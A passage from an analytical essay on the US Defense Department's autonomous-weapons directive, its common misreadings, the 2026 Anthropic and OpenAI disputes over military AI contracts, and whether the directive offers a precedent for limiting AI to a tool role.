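The most favourable reading is that the official meant no weapon goes on a mission without a responsible human's authorisation, not that a human must approve each attack. This would be consistent with the directive, which requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to use appropriate care. The rest of the statement fits this reading, since the official also spoke of keeping a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on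 the operator and the chain of command.

The directive still does not state what the official claimed. It does not mention a loop or what has "always" been the case. The official also placed an operator in the loop when using autonomous capabilities, but the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further action by its operator. The person who authorises an operation, typically a commander, does so before the weapon selects a target. The official's sentence would be true only if it said "commander" instead of "operator" and "before using" instead of "when using".

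The official was responding to a worry Senator Gallego expressed in the same article, that AI would take humans out of decisions in the "kill chain". Someone with that worry would probably take the official's statement as a promise that a person approves each target, which the directive doesn't require.

The ambiguity extends beyond the Pentagon. In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) notes that legislators often use the term "the loop". His examples include Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who called for "a very strong human in the loop" in AI decisions. DiNapoli describes the loop as a concept that generally represents a decision-making process. This seems to match how people use the phrase, but it leaves open which decision they mean.

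In his 2021 speech alone, Murray described several people who could count as the human in the loop. He recalled commanders and their lawyers discussing a strike around a map board, then described the person who approves an order to the artillery and the soldier who pulls the trigger. An army could automate the last two roles, keep the discussion at the map board, and still say that a human was in the loop.

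Officials have used other phrases that don't match the policy. Horowitz recalls a senior Air Force official who spoke of a commitment to "meaningful human control", the standard that campaigners want and the US government opposes. Horowitz says that in such a large military, senior leaders will occasionally say things that are not official policy. He also notes that the official was discussing control over the use of force in general, not over an individual weapon.

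### The opposite error

Believing that the directive imposes no requirements is also a mistake. Horowitz writes that advocacy groups seemed to believe the Pentagon was "stockpiling killer robots in the basement". He doesn't name the groups, and in the best-documented early reading by an advocacy group, Human Rights Watch interpreted the directive as stricter than it was.

People who correct the ban myth sometimes go too far and say that the policy restricts nothing. Kahn writes that the 2012 policy "did not place any restrictions on development nor use", but her article then describes the extra review that some weapons must pass before anyone can develop them. Horowitz wants the department to explain that its policy "does not prohibit or restrict autonomous weapon systems of any sort", and then adds that some of them need an additional review. A requirement that three senior officials approve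 a weapon before the Army can field it is a restriction in the ordinary sense of the word.

NOTUS made a related mistake when it reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it. The 2023 text contains the testing rules described earlier, which apply to AI inside a weapon. The claim may be true of AI software that is not part of a weapon.

Allen and Horowitz agree that the directive is not a ban but disagree about how burdensome it is. In his CSIS article, Allen calls the review "incredibly rigorous". He counts 11 requirements in the 2012 version on top of the usual legal, safety and ethical standards, and notes that a programme also needed signatures from two under secretaries and the country's highest-ranking military officer. Horowitz considers the review a simple checklist.

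Both descriptions are partly right, because a programme's staff can find the criteria familiar and still struggle to get three very senior people to sign. But Allen suggests that the strongest proof of the review's rigour is that nobody had attempted it, which is weak evidence. People might equally have avoided the review because they thought autonomous weapons were illegal, which is the confusion he was trying to clear up, or because the weapons they wanted were exempt.

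### Whether belief in a ban slowed military programmes

Horowitz claims that these myths are "holding back" the Pentagon's ability to expand autonomy in its weapons, because people fear bureaucratic constraints that don't exist. One of the myths he lists is that the directive limits research and prototyping, a belief that could discourage a project long before any review. If he is right, misreading the directive has had some of the effects of a ban.

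His evidence is mostly his own experience in the office that rewrote the directive. He names no weapon that a service dropped or delayed because of the myth, and he does not estimate the time or money lost. Kahn similarly claims that some leaders treated the review as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" to developing autonomous systems, but she does not name a programme either.

Pelini is the closest thing to a documented case. His division handled capabilities and requirements for counter-drone weapons, so his belief could have led it not to ask manufacturers for automatic modes. However, the Pentagon's story mentions no design that the office rejected for this reason. The military was also already protecting its bases with C-RAM, which can fire automatically. The belief evidently had not stopped that system, though it might have affected newer ones.

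Other causes could also explain why there were few or no applications for review. Some weapons were not technically ready, as Horowitz thinks is true of an autonomous tank. Some officers may have understood the directive and still not wanted to ask three senior officials for approval. To separate these causes, researchers would need internal records, such as a requirements document that ruled out autonomy and cited the directive as the reason, but nobody seems to have published one.

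By 2026, the Pentagon was seeking far more money for autonomous warfare despite confusion about the directive. According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. Much of that money might go to drones that never select their own targets, so the figures don't show that Horowitz was wrong. But CSIS blamed the United States' lag behind Ukraine and Russia in drone-coordination software on top-down planning and too much effort spent connecting old systems, and did not mention a belief that autonomous weapons were banned.

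## How the directive was used in the 2026 disputes over military AI contracts

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, so a company that accepted those terms could not rely on the directive to stop the military from letting its model choose and attack targets alone. A company that objected to this use needed its own limit, either in the contract or in the way it delivered the model.

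### The "any lawful use" policy

In a memorandum on AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth committed the department to using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

AI companies usually have usage policies that list what customers may not do with their models. Under the new contract language, the law would be the only limit on the military's use. That limit may not include Directive 3000.09, which is an internal policy and not a statute. A use that broke the directive might still count as "lawful" under a contract, though the officials responsible would have to answer to the department.

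The memorandum also made department policy look less permanent. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements, and it included testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure, so it is unclear whether the board could waive any part of it. But even before President Trump ordered an update in June, a company that relied on the directive to restrain the military had reason to wonder how long it would stay unchanged.

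### Anthropic's refusal

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Judge Rita Lin set out this background in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in one of the lawsuits that followed.

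In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, for about three months. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the limits "just not workable" and Amodei objecting that a Pentagon draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

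Michael also wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. The directive does distinguish between them, since it exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review. Michael's office takes part in that review, so he may have meant only that the same weapon can serve both purposes.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

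Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", so he did not object to them in principle. His objection was that current AI models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that choose and attack targets automatically and "take humans out of the loop entirely". This definition seems narrower than the directive's. A gun battery that fires by itself while a soldier stands ready to stop it is autonomous under the directive, but it does not take humans out of the loop entirely. Anthropic might therefore have accepted some weapons that meet the directive's definition.

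The day after the refusal, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers had asked their company's chief scientist for limits like Anthropic's on military use of its Gemini models.

### The two court cases

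Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two different procurement laws.

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and set aside its designation as a supply-chain risk. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". An email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, was awkward for the government. It contained new contract language and the comment "I think we are very close here." Lin noted that the department was still free to choose another vendor.

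Anthropic lost the other case, which concerned a broader law from 2018. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing its job, whatever that person's motive. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote off switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes every new version of Claude through training, and that the department could not keep using old ones. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law dealt with subversive and deceptive acts, not with a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

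On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The government's appeal in the California case was also unresolved in October, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. As of early December, only the designation under the 2018 law appears to remain in force.

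These rulings were based on procurement law, free speech and due process, and did not settle what Directive 3000.09 requires. But they affect how much companies will rely on it. If the September ruling stands, a company that insists on its own ban risks losing its defence business, including work for other contractors on the department's systems, so agreeing to follow existing policy is much safer.

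### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day the government cut off Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three "red lines". One of them is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems."

The contract language that OpenAI published with this list is weaker than the list itself. It lets the department use the model for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. It bars the model from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The restriction on other high-stakes decisions similarly applies only where those authorities require a person's approval.

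The next sentence cites "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" and requires any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to go through rigorous verification, validation and testing before deployment. The published language does not mention senior review or appropriate levels of human judgment.

OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March that covered only surveillance. Under it, the department "shall not" intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including by buying commercial data about them. This wording also refers to applicable law, but it prohibits something specific, and the prohibition applies whether or not another policy requires it. The two sides could have rewritten the sentence on autonomous weapons in the same way, but they left it unchanged.

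### What each kind of clause would forbid

Suppose the Army wanted a large AI model to direct a group of the radar-hunting munitions described earlier and choose which enemy radars they attack, without anyone approving each target. Suppose also that the weapon had passed its tests and legal review, and that senior officials had approved it twice.

Anthropic's contract would very probably forbid this. Its clause banned a use outright, so the ban would stay the same even if the Pentagon rewrote or abolished Directive 3000.09.

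OpenAI's clause applies only where human control is required, and that condition would probably not be met. No department policy requires human control of this weapon, if control means that a person approves its attacks. The directive requires a design that allows appropriate human judgment, and the senior officials have already found that the munition meets this standard. The word "control" weakens the clause further, because a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive requires judgment rather than control, and that the clause is therefore irrelevant to most autonomous weapons.

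OpenAI could reply that "human control" in the contract loosely means whatever human role the directive requires. The clause would then forbid using the model in a weapon that left commanders and operators no room for appropriate judgment, but the directive already rules out such a weapon. Under either reading, the clause prohibits nothing that the department's own policy doesn't already prohibit.

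It may still forbid something in a few cases. The 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions is a policy that requires human control while it remains in force. Rules of engagement for an operation might also require a person to approve attacks, although it is unclear whether they count as "Department policy".

The clause also gives OpenAI a right it would not otherwise have. A company cannot normally enforce another organisation's internal rules, but once a contract includes those rules, breaking them is a breach of contract. OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement, but this right is useful only if OpenAI learns of the breach.

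### Which version of the directive applies

A contract can refer to a policy as it stood on a certain date or as officials later revise it. The difference became important when President Trump ordered the update to Directive 3000.09.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its terms. The contract's sentence on testing supports this because it gives the directive's date. If a new directive dropped some of the testing rules, OpenAI could still cite the 2023 version.

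The sentence on human control refers to cases where policy "requires" such control, without saying whether that means policy in February 2026 or policy at the time of use. On the second reading, the limit would loosen or tighten with the department's rules. OpenAI's explanation favours the first reading and might help in a dispute, but it appears on a web page, not in the contract. OpenAI published only the contract language it considered relevant, so other parts may settle the question.

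Tying a contract to the 2023 text of the directive also does less for human control than for testing. The contract can preserve the directive's testing requirements, but the directive has no general rule that a person must approve attacks. If a later version added one, the contract would not include it.

Anthropic's ban avoids all these questions, but it could outlast the reason for it. Amodei justified it by saying that AI "today" is not reliable enough. If models became reliable enough, the ban would still apply until the parties renegotiated it.

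### OpenAI's safeguards outside the contract

OpenAI's best argument is that a company should be able to check how the military uses its model. Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on delivering the model only through the cloud, running its own "safety stack" of protective software, and having security-cleared engineers work with the government. The software includes classifiers that examine how people use the model, and OpenAI says these will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

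Anthropic had no comparable way to enforce its ban. Judge Lin's order describes the restriction as purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or change a model or shut it down once the department had it. If the military had secretly used Claude in an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might never have known. OpenAI is therefore better able to detect a violation, although Anthropic had the stronger promise from the department.

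The cloud restriction makes some autonomous weapons impractical, but not all of them. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its agreement does not allow. That is true of a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its communications. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send orders to drones over a radio link. If no operator had to approve those orders, the drones and the model together would seem to be an autonomous weapon system under the directive.

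The classifiers and engineers would have to catch the rest. OpenAI describes its staff as "in the loop", but this means that they help with the deployment and improve the system over time, not that they approve attacks. The company also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which could conflict with its promise to allow all lawful purposes. The published language does not make clear which would prevail if the Army's munition were lawful but OpenAI's software would not direct it.

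The appeals court's ruling makes such a refusal risky. The Pentagon complained, among other things, that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails, and OpenAI seems to have more power to do this during a deployment than Anthropic did. According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

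In an internal message written on the day of the deal and leaked to the press, Amodei called the safety layer that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He apologised for the message in a later Anthropic statement. The phrase seems an unfair description of the classifiers, which could detect misuse that would go unnoticed with a contract alone. It would be a fairer description of the sentence on autonomous weapons, if that were OpenAI's only safeguard.

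### Whether the directive's tests make Anthropic's ban unnecessary

Anthropic's best argument is about reliability, and Lin accepts much of the background to it. Lin's order lists as undisputed that large language models can produce responses that diverge from their developers' goals, and that the risk is higher when the models act with little human supervision. In his emails, Amodei said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not a challenge to the military's expertise. He also offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but says the department did not accept.

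A good reply is that the directive already requires realistic testing. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets, it should fail those tests, which would make a ban redundant.

This depends on how much one trusts the tests. The department itself tests weapons that one of its own services wants, and a model that makes rare but serious mistakes could pass a limited set of trials. The January memorandum pressed testers to move faster. It also called for the military to have new AI models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to discover unusual failures. Anthropic's ban was a second check by people who know the model well and have less reason to want the weapon. That seems a reasonable request from a supplier, at least until the department shows how its tests would deal with rare but serious mistakes.

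### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that the department, not a private company, must determine what its AI tools can safely do, as Lin summarised its position in the introduction to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. If each supplier added its own restrictions, commanders would also have to keep track of which model they could use for what.

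Michael gave a more practical example in the litigation, stating that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack by a drone swarm could hardly wait for that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Anthropic says its exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". Still, someone would have to grant any emergency exception to a ban.

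The department was also worried about depending on one supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access to it would mean. This concern is a better reason to buy from several companies than to punish one of them.

The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic had no reason to worry. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Michael considered Anthropic's two concerns "red herrings", according to Pirate Wires.

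The directive weakens the Pentagon's case here. Parnell described what the department wanted in February 2026, but its policy allows weapons that attack without a person's approval, and the department could want them later. "Human involvement" is also a very easy standard to meet, because a commander meets it by authorising a mission. Someone who believed that the directive required a human in the loop would have found Parnell's assurance much more convincing than it was. If the department had no plans for such weapons, accepting Anthropic's limit would have restricted it little for the time being, although it would have set a precedent for other suppliers.

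### What lawyers and former officials said

Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the government's actions, as did a group of former national security officials and a group of 149 former judges. Someone could oppose those actions and still think the directive is an adequate safeguard.

Lawyers writing about the appeal have also focused on procurement law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. A narrower reading of the law would let companies insist on outright bans in future contracts with less fear of exclusion.

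Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) comes closer to addressing what "lawful" means. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The article argues that how soldiers can uphold these duties when they use algorithms in targeting decisions is still unresolved, and that states have debated for about a decade whether they need new binding rules. A contract that allows "any lawful use" therefore leaves some hard legal questions to the Pentagon's own lawyers, who would usually answer them before a weapon is fielded and without publishing their reasons.

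## Whether the directive shows that states accept tool-only limits on AI

Some writers want governments to limit AI to being a tool that advises people or carries out their decisions but never acts by itself. An obvious objection is that AI that acts by itself is too useful for any government to give up. If the world's strongest military had already banned weapons that choose their own targets, that would be a good reply to the objection, so the misreading of Directive 3000.09 also matters outside the Pentagon.

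The argument would go as follows:

1. US policy forbids weapons to choose and attack targets by themselves.
2. The United States thereby gives up something of military value.
3. Other states accept the same limit.
4. So a tool-only limit on AI more widely has a precedent.

This is a reconstruction. Writers have published parts of the argument, but nobody seems to have put all four steps together.

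### Where parts of the argument appear

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a detailed case for confining AI to tools. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He wants governments to close the "gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, which could be very capable but would stay under meaningful human control.

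Aguirre argues that governments can set limits on AI "as we have for nuclear technologies, weapons of mass destruction, space weapons" and a few other things, including eugenics. As in the argument above, he reasons from limits that states have accepted to one they could accept. But his list does not include autonomous weapons.

The Future of Life Institute connects autonomous weapons with wider AI policy. Its position paper calls them a new category of weapons of mass destruction. The institute also wants governments to go beyond non-binding principles, so that "the correct policy precedents are set in the near term". This describes a precedent that campaigners still hope to set, which is a more careful claim than saying that states have already set one.

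On a separate page of myths and facts, the Future of Life Institute comes closer to claiming that the limit already exists, writing that today's drones are semi-autonomous and "already keep a human in the loop". This may be true of most drones, but it describes how they work, not a rule that anyone has to follow. The description may also be getting out of date. According to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

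According to the same page, a mandate for human control would not affect missile defence, because its targets are not people. The rule the institute wants would therefore let a gun battery choose and shoot down missiles by itself. A tool-only limit would forbid that, so even this campaign is asking for a looser limit.

### US policy does not contain the ban

The premise about US policy is false as stated, because the directive sets out a procedure for permitting autonomous weapons rather than banning them. It also provides for exports, which would be unnecessary if the US had renounced these weapons. Human Rights Watch notes that the 2023 text allows international sales and transfers of the weapons it covers, subject to existing rules on technology security and disclosure to foreign governments.

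The United States also defends the technology abroad. In a March 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated functions for selecting and engaging targets can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". If this is right, a tool-only limit on weapons would sometimes lead to more civilian deaths. The American position therefore includes a humanitarian argument against the limit as well as a wish to keep options open.

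There is no public record of the US military fielding an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets. This is weak evidence that the United States accepts a tool-only limit on AI, because senior officials have said that the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Under international law, a practice can become a binding custom if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. The officers who thought that policy required a human in the loop are not evidence of such a belief, because they were mistaken about an internal Pentagon document and were not expressing a view about international law. The US government has consistently opposed new binding international rules on autonomous weapons.

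The premise becomes true if weakened to "US policy requires senior approval before some weapons may choose and attack targets by themselves", but this also changes what the argument can prove.

### Whether the United States gives up anything of military value

The cost of a limit matters because a state's acceptance of a free one is poor evidence that it would accept an expensive one.

Horowitz says that the directive prohibits nothing, which would mean the United States has given up no weapon. He adds that its requirements place no "undue burden" on a military service.

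This seems to understate the drawbacks a little. Suppose the tests and the two senior approvals delay the radar-hunting munition by nine months. Horowitz himself thinks autonomous weapons are increasingly critical, because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If he is right, nine months without the munition is a real loss. His best answer would be that the Army would have to do most of the testing anyway, so the review itself adds much less than nine months.

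In peacetime, a nine-month delay does little harm, because nobody needs to fire the munition. In a war, the delay could lead to deaths, but the deputy secretary could waive the senior review for urgent military need. The testing rules would still apply, so some delay might remain.

If some programmes ended because officers wrongly believed the directive banned autonomous weapons, the military did lose something of value. But nobody in the government decided to accept this loss, so it does not show that the United States was willing to forgo such weapons.

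The review may also increase trust among troops, as mentioned earlier, and Horowitz thinks the directive sends a useful signal to other countries. To the extent that he is right, the review is more like ordinary quality control than a sacrifice.

Complying with the directive takes the United States some time and money but does not deprive it of any capability. Aguirre's proposal would require a far greater sacrifice. He writes that AI companies are pursuing a large part of the world's $100 trillion in annual economic output, and that governments privately see a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Even if he is only roughly right about the stakes, a government's willingness to accept extra reviews is very weak evidence that it would give up economic and military gains on that scale.

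### Voluntary declarations on military AI

If the United States has not accepted a tool-only limit on AI, other states cannot have accepted "the same limit". They might have accepted their own tool-only limits, which would support the argument better than the directive does.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department issued on 9 November 2023, is the American-led text with the most support. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is a voluntary statement of good practice. Horowitz presents the directive and this declaration as "a role model" for countries making their own decisions about "incorporating autonomy into their weapon systems". That is advice on how to build such weapons responsibly, so a state can follow it without accepting that it should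 not build them.

The United States had proposed something similar, a voluntary "code of conduct", in the UN talks in 2021. Human Rights Watch reports that the proposal won little support, mainly because many states wanted a treaty by then.

 (The reason is an inference, but the same review counts more than 70 countries that were calling for one by early 2023.)

A newer voluntary declaration drew less support. It came from the third summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 as part of a series the Netherlands started in 2023. Capacity, a technology trade publication, reported that only 35 of the 85 states attending signed it. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The series will continue in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security.

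### The UN votes and the weapons talks of 2026

Support looks much broader at the United Nations. The General Assembly passed the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. One of its committees had approved it a month earlier by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported the next such resolution, apparently in October 2026.

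However, a state could vote for the 2025 resolution without accepting any limit on its own weapons. In the resolution, the UN General Assembly affirmed that existing international law applies to autonomous weapons. Its main request, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, is that the UN weapons talks in Geneva finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". Such resolutions are also not legally binding.

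The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

By September 2026, a majority of the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) wanted to start negotiating. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 76 states ready to negotiate from the existing draft, including 70 members of the convention. The group, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, also counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a legally binding agreement. The split was closer among the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session, of which 13 supported a binding agreement, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

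The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, leaving open whether it will be legally binding. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said that Russia had insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

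"Dead end" is a bit too strong, since the members now have a mandate and a deadline. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded to the Associated Press that it could also be viewed pessimistically. But the outcome does not show that states accept a limit. Some of the countries furthest ahead with the technology refused to commit themselves, and the argument depends most on their consent.

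Rauf suggested that the states in favour of a treaty might eventually negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with cluster munitions in the Oslo Process. Such a treaty would limit the states that joined it, but the United States and Russia never joined the cluster munitions treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

Even a successful treaty might not impose a tool-only limit. About 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, far fewer than the 130 that support some kind of binding agreement. Many of the others want to ban certain autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The draft rules call for "appropriate human judgement and control", according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36. That phrase combines the American word "judgement"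 with the campaigners' word "control", and it does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack.

### British and NATO standards

America's closest allies have standards about as flexible as its own. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, compares them. British defence policy of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight". A related British document uses the term "meaningful human control" but provides for it through "context-appropriate human involvement", which restores the flexibility. NATO's AI principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

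The article calls the American, British and NATO standards "siblings", which seems right, since all three contain the word "appropriate" and none bans machines outright from choosing targets. The standards are decent evidence that several governments want people to stay responsible for the use of force, but not that those governments have confined AI to advising people and carrying out their specific decisions.

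The Cove also describes 42 other states as advocating "meaningful human control" in a joint statement of September 2025. But the statement's main point was that the Geneva draft was ready for negotiation, and that draft uses the looser phrase about appropriate judgement and control. Neither Britain nor Australia signed the statement.

### What the United States and China said in November 2026

President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to a Voice of America report that month, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine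 Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

If both governments meant this as a tool-only limit, it would be the best evidence for the argument so far, because it would cover the two countries with the most advanced AI. But Bessent's wording does not require such a limit, since a commander who only authorises the mission would count as "involved". Without a written text, it is also hard to know whether the two sides agreed to the same thing, and neither could easily hold the other to it.

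The statements do show that both governments want to be seen supporting human control. Campaigners can quote the statements when they ask for a written commitment.

### What would have to be shown about AI in general

Even if states banned every weapon that chooses its own targets, anyone citing the ban as a precedent for a tool-only limit on all AI would still need to argue that a rule for weapons should extend to other AI.

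Supporters of tool-only limits would have to show that the reasons for restricting autonomous weapons also apply to other AI systems. People object to autonomous weapons because the weapons kill, soldiers must follow the law of war, and someone has to answer for mistakes. An AI system that runs chemistry experiments without supervision raises few of these concerns. Aguirre's reason for limiting such systems is that people could not control an AI much more capable than themselves. A government could accept either argument and reject the other.

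The two limits would also have to cover roughly the same systems. Aguirre is most worried about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone is highly autonomous, but it does only one thing and is not at all intelligent, so it lacks the combination he wants to prevent. A ban on weapons like the Harpy would be a precedent for restricting autonomy alone, which in one way goes further than he needs.

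Checking compliance would be different too. Aguirre would measure and cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, which he thinks is practical because only a few companies make the specialised chips. A weapon's autonomy may depend on a single software setting, which a foreign inspector would struggle to verify. The success or failure of a weapons ban would therefore not settle whether his scheme could be enforced.

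Finally, they would have to show that the limit keeps decisions with people. The Cove describes a hypothetical case in which an Australian commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI, and a legal adviser has thirty. The commander makes a specific decision, so the AI counts as a tool. But the commander did not build the model and cannot fully check its reasoning.

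The article's real example is Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to help identify people as targets. Journalists who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers reported in 2024 that staff approved some of its recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military disputed the reporting and said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". By the military's account, Lavender already complied with a tool-only limit, but if the journalists were right, staff can leave most of the judgment to the machine even under such a limit.

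Aguirre's list contains better precedents than the directive, although they vary in quality. Space weapons are a doubtful precedent. In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 123 to 52 for a resolution against being the first to place weapons in outer space, according to the United Nations, so a large minority opposed even that. Chemical weapons are a much stronger precedent, because almost every state has joined a treaty that bans them, and the United States destroyed a large declared stockpile to comply. But that treaty bans a kind of weapon and does not address who or what may decide to use it.

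### The directive as a precedent for licensing

The directive does support a more modest argument, as a precedent for licensing. It treats a weapon's ability to choose and attack targets as a reason for extra testing and approval. Under licensing, someone who wants to build or use a risky system must likewise first satisfy an authority that it is safe enough.

Aguirre also proposes licensing. He would bar the most dangerous systems and regulate others in tiers, with riskier systems needing extensive guarantees of safety and controllability "before development and deployment". The directive requires its two approvals at nearly the same points, before formal development and before fielding.

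The directive also has an approval rule that AI regulators might find useful, because it depends mainly on what a weapon does without a person and doesn't require anyone to measure how intelligent the weapon is. A similar rule for civilian AI might require a company to get approval for an agent that moves customers' money without asking them, but not for one that only prepares transfers for customers to confirm.

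An exemption of this kind gives designers a reason to keep a person in charge. The Army could avoid senior review by having an operator approve each of the munition's targets. Aguirre wants liability law to create a similar incentive by imposing strict liability for harm caused by the most dangerous AI systems and shielding developers of more limited and controllable ones from it. Someone who wants more AI systems to remain tools could therefore use the directive as an example of such an incentive, even though it does not require any weapon to remain a tool.

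### Is it weak even as a licence?

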